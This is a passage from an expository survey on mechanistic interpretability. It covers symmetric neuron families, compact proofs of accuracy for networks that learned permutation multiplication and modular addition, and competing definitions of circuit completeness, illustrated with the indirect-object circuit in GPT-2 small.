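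More recent measures also score layers. *SEIS* (2026) gives the early layers of a ResNet-18, another convolutional network, about 0.95 for equivariance, with scores falling gradually in deeper layers. Its score for invariance, which is high if activations stay the same when the picture changes, rises from 0.11 to 0.34. This fits the observation that rotated families are most common in early layers. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tracks each layer during training, in both transformers and convolutional networks.

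### Does a symmetric network have symmetric neurons?

A network as a whole can be symmetric even if some of its neurons have no exact counterpart. Bökman and Kahl give a simple example, a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, which receives only the first input and has an outgoing weight of zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, but no neuron responds to the second input as this one responds to the first.

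They also proved that this can't happen in a ReLU network with one hidden layer if both weight matrices are square and invertible, an assumption that excludes idle neurons like this one. Each transformation of the input can then only reorder the hidden neurons and multiply their activations by positive numbers.

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that if left-facing and right-facing pictures are equally common in the training data, a realistic convolutional network should be close to a renumbered version of its own mirror image. Each neuron should then be roughly symmetric or have a mirrored twin. Their reasoning is that repeating the training with mirrored starting weights and mirrored pictures produces an exact mirror image of the original network, apart from small effects at the edges of the picture, and that both training runs are equally likely. The argument also depends on an earlier conjecture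 that we can usually average two networks trained on the same data without losing accuracy, as long as we renumber the neurons of one to match the other.

To test this, Bökman and Kahl mirrored a network's weights, matched the mirrored network's neurons to the original ones by their activations, averaged the two networks and measured how much accuracy the averaged network lost. Some of the networks were trained with an extra objective that penalised different outputs for a picture and its mirror image.

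| Network | Averaged with | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, ordinary training | Its own mirror image | 4.0% |
| VGG11, ordinary training | A separately trained VGG11 | 5.1% |
| VGG11, extra mirror objective | Its own mirror image | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, older standard training | Its own mirror image | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, extra mirror objective | Its own mirror image | 0.5% |

The ordinary VGG11 networks were only a little closer to their own mirror images than to other networks. With the extra objective, the networks became almost perfectly symmetric by this measure. The result for ResNet-50, a larger network, is more impressive because averaging two separately trained copies had reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points in earlier work.

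The test could still miss an exceptional neuron. If one neuron has an extra weight of 1 and its mirrored twin doesn't, averaging the network gives both an extra weight of 0.5. Unless the input to that weight is common in the test pictures, accuracy will hardly change.

The same experiments revealed a small asymmetry that affects accuracy. Standard ResNets process pictures 224 pixels wide, and some of their layers read every second position, starting at the left edge. Because the width is even, these layers never reach the right edge and treat the two sides slightly differently. Mirroring all the weights of the older ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. When Bökman and Kahl trained a similar network on pictures 225 pixels wide, mirroring had no effect. They conclude that networks seem to learn to compensate for the uneven sampling. If so, some of the differences between left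 and right are a learned correction rather than noise.

A neuron may also lack a twin because the training pictures made one unnecessary. Bökman and Kahl give the example of elephant skin, which often has wrinkles in several directions in the same photograph. A small network could recognise elephants from wrinkles in one direction and use the spare neurons for something else. It would treat ordinary photographs and their mirror images alike, but might fail on a picture with wrinkles only in other directions.

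### The 2026 theorem

In January 2026, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved a much more general result. They assume that a network is identifiable, which means that any other weights that compute the same function differ from its own only by a harmless change such as renumbering the neurons. The argument is short for a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x). Suppose its output stays the same when R mirrors the picture:

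W₂σ(W₁Rx) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The left-hand side is a network with W₁R in place of W₁. Since it computes the same function, its weights can differ from the original ones only by a renumbering P, and so

W₁R = PW₁.

Mirroring every neuron's incoming weights therefore produces the same neurons in a different order, so each neuron is either symmetric or the exact mirror image of another neuron. The full proof extends this argument to deeper networks and other symmetries.

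An idle neuron can keep a layer from being equivariant even when the network as a whole is. In one of Shahverdi and colleagues' examples, one hidden neuron computes σ(x₁ + x₂) and another computes σ(2x₁ + 3x₂), but the second is idle because its outgoing weight is zero. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, −2σ(x₁ + x₂), but the idle neuron has no counterpart under the swap. Setting its incoming weights to zero makes every layer equivariant without changing the function. The theorem therefore guarantees only that an equivariant network can be given equivariant layers.

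Under these conditions, a neuron that affects the output can't be the only one in its symmetric family with an extra connection. But the conditions are strict, and researchers haven't established identifiability for deep ReLU networks in general. One obstacle is that σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so a pair of ReLU neurons can pass a signal through unchanged, which allows very different weights to compute the same function. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry signals past a layer and are common in modern networks.

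More importantly for exceptional neurons, the theorem requires exact symmetry. If a network is only approximately symmetric, the theorem doesn't limit how far one neuron can depart from its family. It also doesn't explain the curve detectors, because a classifier of ordinary photographs is unlikely to treat upside-down pictures exactly like upright ones.

Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to see whether the predicted structure appears when the symmetry is only approximate. They sorted the 64 neurons in the first layer into symmetric neurons, several kinds of matched pairs, and neurons that fitted no category. They also measured how well a fixed linear rule predicted the effect of mirroring on the whole layer. In classifiers, the rule's median error was 7.7% with tanh and 19% with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh.

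### The cost of exact symmetry

In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) offer a possible reason why approximate symmetry is so common. We can make any function symmetric by applying it to every transformed version of an input and averaging the results. They asked how many of these versions we need.

If the group has |G| transformations and the set of possible functions is rich enough, exact symmetry requires all |G| of them. But to reduce the average squared asymmetry to a fraction ε of its original size, it is enough to use about

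2.67 × (ln|G| + 0.7) / ε

versions, and a random selection will do. For example, an input of 20 numbers has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of sign flips. Exact symmetry requires all of them, but about 390 are enough to remove 90% of the asymmetry.

The saving disappears for small groups. For 16 rotations and the same ε, the formula gives 93, which is more than the whole group, so we might as well use all 16. The theorem is about averaging a function's outputs, not about training, and we can't use it to predict how symmetric the neurons inside a network will be. It makes it less surprising that approximate symmetry is common, but it doesn't explain why InceptionV1 has ten imperfect curve detectors.

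The guarantee also covers only the average over inputs. Tahmasebi and Weber show that no comparable guarantee can hold for every input and every function at once. Even for a single input, a guarantee for every function that changes at a limited rate can again require a number of versions proportional to |G|. A function can therefore pass the quick test for symmetry and still be badly asymmetric on a rare input, just as the template for the sixteen neurons had a small average error but failed whenever the signal appeared.

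## What did formal proofs reveal about networks that learned group multiplication?

Some small networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all in about two seconds. This makes it much easier to check whether an explanation based on symmetry is right than it is for an image classifier, which nobody can test on every possible photograph. The best-measured case is a set of 100 networks that learned to multiply permutations. One explanation led to a strong mathematical guarantee for 45 of them. Another 45 were also accurate but did not fit the pattern that the explanation describes.

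### The task

A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them, such as "swap the objects in positions 1 and 2 and leave the rest alone". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. We multiply two permutations x and y by applying y first and then x, and the result, xy, is also one of the 120. Every permutation x has an inverse, x⁻¹, which undoes it. The 120 permutations, together with this multiplication, form the group S5.

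The network receives x and y and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers z. Its answer is the z with the highest score. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions, and the training set in the main experiment was 40% of that size. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it computes

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Each neuron therefore consists of three lists of 120 numbers. The first list gives its response l(x) to each left input x, the second gives its response r(y) to each right input y, and the third gives its effect u(z) on each possible answer z. The network receives the permutations as 120 separate symbols. Nothing in its design connects the number for one permutation with the number for another, so any pattern in the lists must have come from training.

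### Two explanations of the same networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representations. A representation ρ replaces each permutation with a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices.

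Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer. The score for z is the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries, which is largest when z = xy. In the network they studied most closely, 7 neurons dealt with the sign representation, 119 with the standard one, and 2 never fired. The two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers kept only that part, the network's loss, which measures how far it is from full confidence in the right answers, fell by 70%.

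Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and reached a different conclusion. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices. They noticed instead that a typical neuron's responses take only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, the left response depends only on which position x moves to position 1, and the right response depends only on where y moves position 5:

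| Position p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left response if x moves p to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right response if y moves 5 to p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two responses cancel exactly when y moves position 5 to a position that x then moves to position 1, so the neuron outputs zero whenever the correct answer moves 5 to 1. When the correct answer doesn't move 5 to 1, the neuron fires in half of the cases and counts against every answer that does. The ReLU sets its output to zero in the other half, so the network needs other neurons to cover those cases.

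The permutations that move 5 to 1 form a coset. In 228 trained networks, more than 99.2% of the neurons had responses at least partly organised by cosets. Stander and colleagues removed the remaining neurons. Of 128 networks trained on S5, 126 were as accurate as before, but accuracy in the other two fell to 99% and 98%, so a few neurons outside the pattern did affect their answers.

### One neuron for each pair

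The two accounts describe different aspects of one structure. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found a formula that relates the neurons to one another. It starts with five vectors, b₁ to b₅, one for each position, spaced evenly on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The matrices of the standard representation move these vectors onto one another, just as the permutations move the five positions. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that a representation rearranges in this way.

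The network has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, which makes 5 × 5 = 25. For the pair (b, b′), the three lists are, up to scale,

l(x) = b·ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′.

All 25 neurons follow this formula with the same vector a, called the projection vector, and differ only in b and b′. In practice, several neurons often correspond to one pair, but their combined contribution matches that of the other pairs.

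For these five vectors, the formula is simpler than it looks. The projection vector amounts to five numbers, a₁ to a₅, that add up to zero. Take the neuron for the pair (bᵢ, bⱼ), and suppose that x moves position p to position i, while y moves position j to position q. The neuron's activation is

ReLU[aₚ − a_q],

and it subtracts this amount from the score of every answer that moves j to i. (It also adds a constant to all 120 scores, which makes no difference to the answer.) With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), i = 1 and j = 5, this is exactly the neuron in the table.

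We can now add up everything the 25 neurons subtract from one answer z. For each position j, only the neuron for "j moves to z(j)" counts against z. Its q is y(j), and its p is the position that x moves to z(j), which is x⁻¹(z(j)). The trick is to label the five terms by q instead of j. Since j = y⁻¹(q), we get p = x⁻¹zy⁻¹(q). If we write w for the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the total penalty is

ReLU[a_w(1) − a₁] + ReLU[a_w(2) − a₂] + … + ReLU[a_w(5) − a₅].

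The permutations x, y and z now appear only through w. If z is the correct answer, w leaves every position alone and the penalty is zero. If z is wrong, w shuffles the five numbers. Shuffling doesn't change their total, so if the numbers are all different, at least one position must end up with a larger number than before, and the penalty is positive. The correct answer therefore always scores highest, and with the example values the closest wrong answer trails it by 2, whatever x and y are.

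Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, because it is a symmetry in each of the two inputs. If we replace x with gx and each answer z with gz, w stays the same, so the same 120 scores appear in a different order. Multiplying y on the right has a similar effect. Checking the idealised network on one question is therefore enough to check it on all 14,400.

The formula also explains an earlier finding. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks and found that the standard representation appeared more often than the sign-standard representation, even though both use 4×4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for sign-standard has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons, while the standard representation needs 25. For S5, representations appear less often in trained networks as the size of their smallest ρ-set increases.

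The sign representation is a special case that needs only two neurons. Together with the bias, these neurons favour answers with the right parity (even or odd).

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for testing this explanation. We can always prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to guarantee a similar accuracy with less computation. We judge such a compact proof by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and by how much computation the proof takes.

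Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 small Transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to. Running one of them on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A shorter proof, with 2²¹ operations, guaranteed at least 70.2%.

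The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with zero or an average value, whereas a proof in effect replaces it with whatever would harm the network's performance most.

For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed accuracy. A false explanation cannot raise this number above the true accuracy. It can only make the guarantee worse. The program works in four steps:

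1. It builds an idealised network. The explanation assigns each neuron a representation, a ρ-set and a pair of vectors, and the program checks these and works out the weights that the formula predicts.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, which is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one. Because of the symmetry, this takes a single run.
3. For each question, it calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
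4. It counts the questions on which the margin is larger than this difference.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the real network's lead is at most 3 smaller. Then the real network must answer correctly, with a lead of at least 2. If its lead could be 6 smaller, the question does not count towards the guarantee, although the network may well answer it correctly.

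The third step has to avoid computing all 120 scores for every question, or it would take as long as testing the network directly. Let h be the list of the real neurons' activations on a question and u(z) the list of their effects on answer z, with a tilde for the idealised versions. The difference between the two scores for z is then at most

‖u(z) − ũ(z)‖·‖h‖ + ‖ũ(z)‖·‖h − h̃‖ + |bias(z) − b̃ias(z)|.

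For the terms that depend on z, the program finds the largest values once and reuses them for every question. The work grows with the number of neurons times 120², compared with 120³ for testing every question.

### What happened with 100 networks

The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every question. These times exclude the automated search for an explanation, which the researchers ran several times for each network, keeping the version that gave the best guarantee. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks.

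Most of the other guarantees were useless. The average guarantee over all 100 networks was 50.4%, with roughly half near 100% and half at 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 networks departed from the formula in at least one of two ways. The remaining 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. They account for the entire overall average (0.55 × 91.7% ≈ 50.4%), so the 45 irregular networks must have averaged about zero.

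In some irregular networks, the projection vector varied from neuron to neuron. The change of variables then fails, because relabelling the terms no longer removes x and y from the sum. The scores for one question are no longer a reshuffled copy of the scores for another, so checking one question does little to verify the rest. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the regular ones, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. The projection vectors still followed a pattern, since all those in a given network lay in a single plane.

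In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. These gaps resemble the "holes" among the curve detectors, but here we can work out the consequences. In the full 25-neuron family, only one neuron penalises a wrong answer that differs from the correct one by a single swap, because a swap gives one position a larger number and the other a smaller one. If that neuron is missing, the two answers tie. However, a swap also changes an even permutation into an odd one, so the two sign neurons could break the tie, in which case losing the neuron would break the symmetry without causing any wrong answers.

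When the researchers ran all 100 networks, including the irregular ones, on every question, the average accuracy was 100%. A test of accuracy would therefore not have separated the networks that followed the template from those that didn't. Inspecting single neurons would not have separated them either. In all 100 networks, each neuron was built from one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and its responses were organised by cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that a list of responses with both properties must have the form that their formula gives for a single neuron. The irregular networks departed from the template in the relation between neurons, either because the neurons' projection vectors didn't match or because the set of pairs was incomplete.

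This differs slightly from the case of one exceptional neuron in an otherwise regular family. If projection vectors vary across a whole plane, there may be no majority of similar neurons for an exception to differ from. The experiment is better evidence that a template can fail for a whole network while every neuron looks normal.

A lone exception would lower a compact proof's guarantee only slightly. Suppose one neuron in an otherwise perfectly regular network has a badly wrong response to a single left input x. Only 120 of the 14,400 questions have x on the left, so even if the proof failed on all of them, the guarantee would fall only from 100% to 99.2%. The program examines every question, so it could report where the proof failed, but the guarantee is still an average over questions. A guarantee of 95% leaves 720 questions on which the network might be wrong.

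The explanation did worse on other groups. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of four objects and 100 on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects. They found that 48% of the first set and 78% of the second departed from the formula, and missing pairs were much more common than in S5.

### How much does a failed proof tell us?

A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation would rarely produce one. Wu and colleagues warn that a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. They also wrote a program based on the coset explanation, and it guaranteed 0% for every network they tried, even though the cosets are present. The coset explanation doesn't specify exactly how large each response should be, so the program had to assume the worst about too many details. Some of those assumptions may have been harsher than necessary,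 and there is no mechanical rule for translating an informal explanation into a proof.

For the same reason, the zeros alone do not establish that 45 networks broke the pattern. The researchers found evidence of that by inspecting the networks' weights, using the failed proofs to decide where to look. About ten networks had guarantees below 95% even though inspection found neither kind of departure.

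The guarantees also cover only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the method to loss but got no meaningful bounds. For every network that fitted the explanation, the idealised version described by the formula had a slightly lower loss than the trained network.

### Interventions that could not tell two algorithms apart

Most researchers test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether it behaves as expected. In careful tests of this kind, Stander and colleagues swapped the lists for the left and right inputs, reversed signs, added noise and replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. The networks responded as the coset explanation predicted.

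Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53). Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller group except the trivial one, so it has no useful cosets and the coset explanation cannot be true. The results still went in the same direction as before.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
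|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention, replacing ReLU(t) with |t|, lowered the loss on S5 for a simple reason that has little to do with cosets. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2. In the 25-neuron family, the t/2 parts cancel in the sum for any answer, because the five numbers sum to zero in any order. Only |t|/2 affects the answer, so switching to |t| doubles the useful signal and makes a network that is already right more confident. The loss on S5 fell from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. This had looked like especially good evidence, and Stander and colleagues pointed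 out that the representation account did not predict it. The loss fell in the modular networks too, from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

An intervention that contradicts an explanation is strong evidence against it, but a correct prediction is weak support if other explanations predict the same result. A successful proof, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while a failed attempt is only weak evidence against it, so Wu and colleagues recommend using both methods. Circuit completeness scores also depend on ablation and raise related problems.

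### Modular addition and a residual that turned out to matter

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Adding modulo 59 is like moving around a circle of 59 points. Earlier researchers had worked out that these networks convert numbers into waves, but they knew what the layer of 512 neurons did to the waves only because they had run it on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the layer produces that result.

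Most neurons respond mainly to a wave of one frequency, shifted by an angle φ that differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the answers is also a wave, shifted by almost exactly 2φ. If the inputs are a and b and the possible answer is c, a neuron with frequency k contributes roughly

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ).

With infinitely many neurons, one at every angle, the sum would become an integral:

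∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. A real network has a limited number of neurons at somewhat uneven angles, and each one acts like a rectangle in a rough estimate of the area under a curve. As with the curve detectors, one template and a list of angles describe the whole group.

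In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Their proof guaranteed only an upper bound of 48% to 70% on this error, depending on the frequency. The network has too many neurons at some angles and too few at others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no quick way to prove by how much. Wu and colleagues suspect that the S5 networks with missing pairs also approximate a sum in this way.

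A single wave accounted for more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs, but there was reason to think the rest was more than noise. The main wave's contribution also includes a factor of |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to almost nothing when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle for that frequency. The formula with this factor accounted for 86% of the variance in the network's scores, while a formula without it accounted for 98%, so something in the network was compensating for the factor.

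Yip and colleagues traced the correction to a second, much smaller wave in each neuron, usually with twice the frequency of the main one. The small wave's contribution is proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). When the inputs are nearly opposite, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the small wave supports the correct answer where the main one fails. About 84% of the neurons across the trained networks followed this rule. The small wave is part of the common pattern and belongs in a better template, but a researcher who judged the first template by its fit to the neurons' inputs would have had little reason to look for it.

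Some networks also had a few real exceptions. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting points, long enough to answer every question correctly. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on the input and output sides (ignoring neurons whose largest component was a constant). In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons had different main frequencies on the two sides. Those 27 networks are the closest thing in this research to a regular family with a handful of exceptional neurons, but Yip and colleagues calculated error bounds only for the 100 networks without exceptions, so we don't know whether the exceptional neurons did anything useful.

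### Newer work

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically whether training leads networks to irreducible representations (those that cannot be split into smaller ones) for any finite group. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it, and that two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. It also distinguishes the theorem that a representation-based algorithm gives the right answer from the empirical finding that a trained network uses that algorithm.

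*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies multiplication modulo numbers that aren't prime. Some inputs have no inverse, so the inputs do not form a group, and an explanation based on a single symmetry cannot cover them all. The trained Transformers appear to divide the inputs into separate classes and use a representation-style method within each. These local patterns explain a substantial fraction, but not all, of the networks' scores.

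*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations because they measure accuracy and simplicity together, and notes that the two goals conflict. The main difficulty is scale, which Gross and colleagues had already run into with their one-layer Transformers. The main pattern in the part that controls attention was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a simplified version of that part had only a small error. But that part is the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless. The real errors didn't build up like that, but nobody had a short explanation of why.

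*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network. It starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. For each neuron and each input, the proposed proof keeps the feature with the largest effect and treats the influence of the others as error. In a small language model that writes simple stories, this feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total influence on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this influence raised the figure to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are useful for a single layer, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

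## Do completeness scores for circuits detect the exceptions?

Completeness scores can reveal exceptions, but only those that affect a network's behaviour on the test inputs. Language models are too large to run on every possible text, and compact proofs have so far worked only for much smaller networks. Researchers instead pick a narrow task, propose a circuit for it, ablate parts of the network and measure what changes. Several formulas for measuring this change are now called "completeness", and they detect different kinds of exception.

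### A circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researchers measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

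The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer the three "name mover" heads away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name occurs twice, and keeps what they share, such as their grammar. Setting the outputs to zero instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's usual output.

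### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when only the circuit runs. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K removed. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model M, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the average logit difference. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a gap of 0.46 for its indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

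A circuit is complete if it also keeps pace with the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For every part v, there should be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, that detect the same thing, and it answers correctly if either of them is working. Let the score F be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A. The circuit and the full network both score 1, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. If the researcher then removes A from both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, but the network still has B and scores 1.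 The incompleteness score is |0 − 1| = 1, the largest possible.

Adding B to the circuit solves the problem, because the circuit and the network then always lose the same units. The larger circuit is also minimal, because although removing A alone changes nothing, removing it after B (K = {B}) lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The test shows that B exists, but not what B is like. Suppose B does A's job and also has an extra connection to some rare signal. If we add B to the circuit and describe it as a second copy of A, the circuit passes all three tests even though the description is wrong, because the criteria depend only on which parts are in the circuit, not on how we describe them. An exceptional neuron in a family of curve detectors would usually be in the circuit already, under the family's description, so a completeness test would not flag it. To test the description, we would have to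 replace the neuron with whatever the template predicts and see whether the behaviour changes.

The completeness test is also too large to run in full, because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small incompleteness scores. They then built subsets one head at a time, at each step taking a random selection of heads and adding the one that made the largest difference to the score. This search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

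### Heads that broke the pattern

The three name movers can be described with one template, in which a head attends to the remaining name and copies it. To check whether they had missed any heads that fit it, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Four closely resembled the ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. They suspected that dropout produced the backups. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

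Two more heads, the "negative name movers", fitted the template with the sign reversed. They attend to names as the ordinary name movers do, but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, which reduces its loss when its answer is wrong.

A researcher who tested the two negative heads one at a time might conclude that neither matters much. Removing one from the circuit raises the logit difference from about 3.10 to 3.13, and removing the other raises it to 3.27, but removing both raises it to 4.07.

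Measuring faithfulness would not have revealed these unusual heads. The researchers built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Completeness tests on random subsets were enough to show that the smaller circuit left out real parts of the network, even though it seemed more accurate.

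However, these were attention heads, not neurons. GPT-2's neurons are in separate layers, called MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running normally in all their circuit tests. The neurons matter for the task. When the researchers ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. But since the circuit and the full model had the same neurons, an exceptional neuron could hardly have shown up as missing from the circuit.

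### One name, several formulas

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use "completeness" for what remains when the circuit is removed:

completeness = P(answer without the circuit) / P(answer from the full model).

The ideal value is 0, because a network that has lost everything relevant should no longer give the answer. In their main example, a small model predicts "eat" as the next word in a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat. They found a circuit of 11 neurons with a score of 0.2, so the rest of the network still gave "eat" about a fifth of its original probability. This test is close to Wang and colleagues' test with K fixed as the whole circuit. It requires much less computation than trying millions of subsets, and it would detect unit B in the two-unit example.

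The most common measure is the share of behaviour that the circuit recovers:

share recovered = F(C) / F(M).

Researchers usually call this faithfulness, although people often read it as the fraction of the behaviour that a circuit explains. A similar formula gives the share of loss recovered as (L₀ − L(C)) / (L₀ − L(M)), where L₀ is the model's loss with everything ablated.

Calling the score a "share" is misleading because it can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit that scored 3.48 and another that scored 0.07. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a score above 1 means the parts outside the circuit tend, on balance, to suppress the answer. In the 2024 study, adding features brought the score towards 1, but not steadily, so a larger circuit sometimes had a worse score than a smaller one.

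The table below compares the three formulas on four invented networks. In each, the full network scores 1 and the circuit is unit A alone.

| What the circuit leaves out | Share recovered (ideal: 1) | Share left without the circuit (ideal: 0) | Largest incompleteness score (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare unit that can do A's job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A unit that subtracts 0.5 from A's 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
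| Two units, +0.5 and −0.5, that always cancel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A unit that stays at zero on every test input | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row looks surprising for a test meant to be thorough, but it follows from K containing only parts of the circuit. If both cancelling units are outside the circuit, the test never removes one without the other. Niels and Iván make this criticism in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, using a similar example in which one unit always outputs +1 and another always −1. Adding just one of them to a complete circuit makes it incomplete, and removing that unit makes it complete again. The paper also points out that if K is empty, the incompleteness score is the faithfulness error. An unfaithful circuit therefore fails both tests, and the second failure may add no information.

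There is still no agreed standard for evaluating claims about how networks work, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a unified framework.

### Completeness in attribution graphs

Completeness has yet another meaning for Anthropic's attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of a language model's MLP layers using a limited number of active features. Each graph shows, for a single prompt, how the words of the prompt affect the features and how the features affect one another and the answer.

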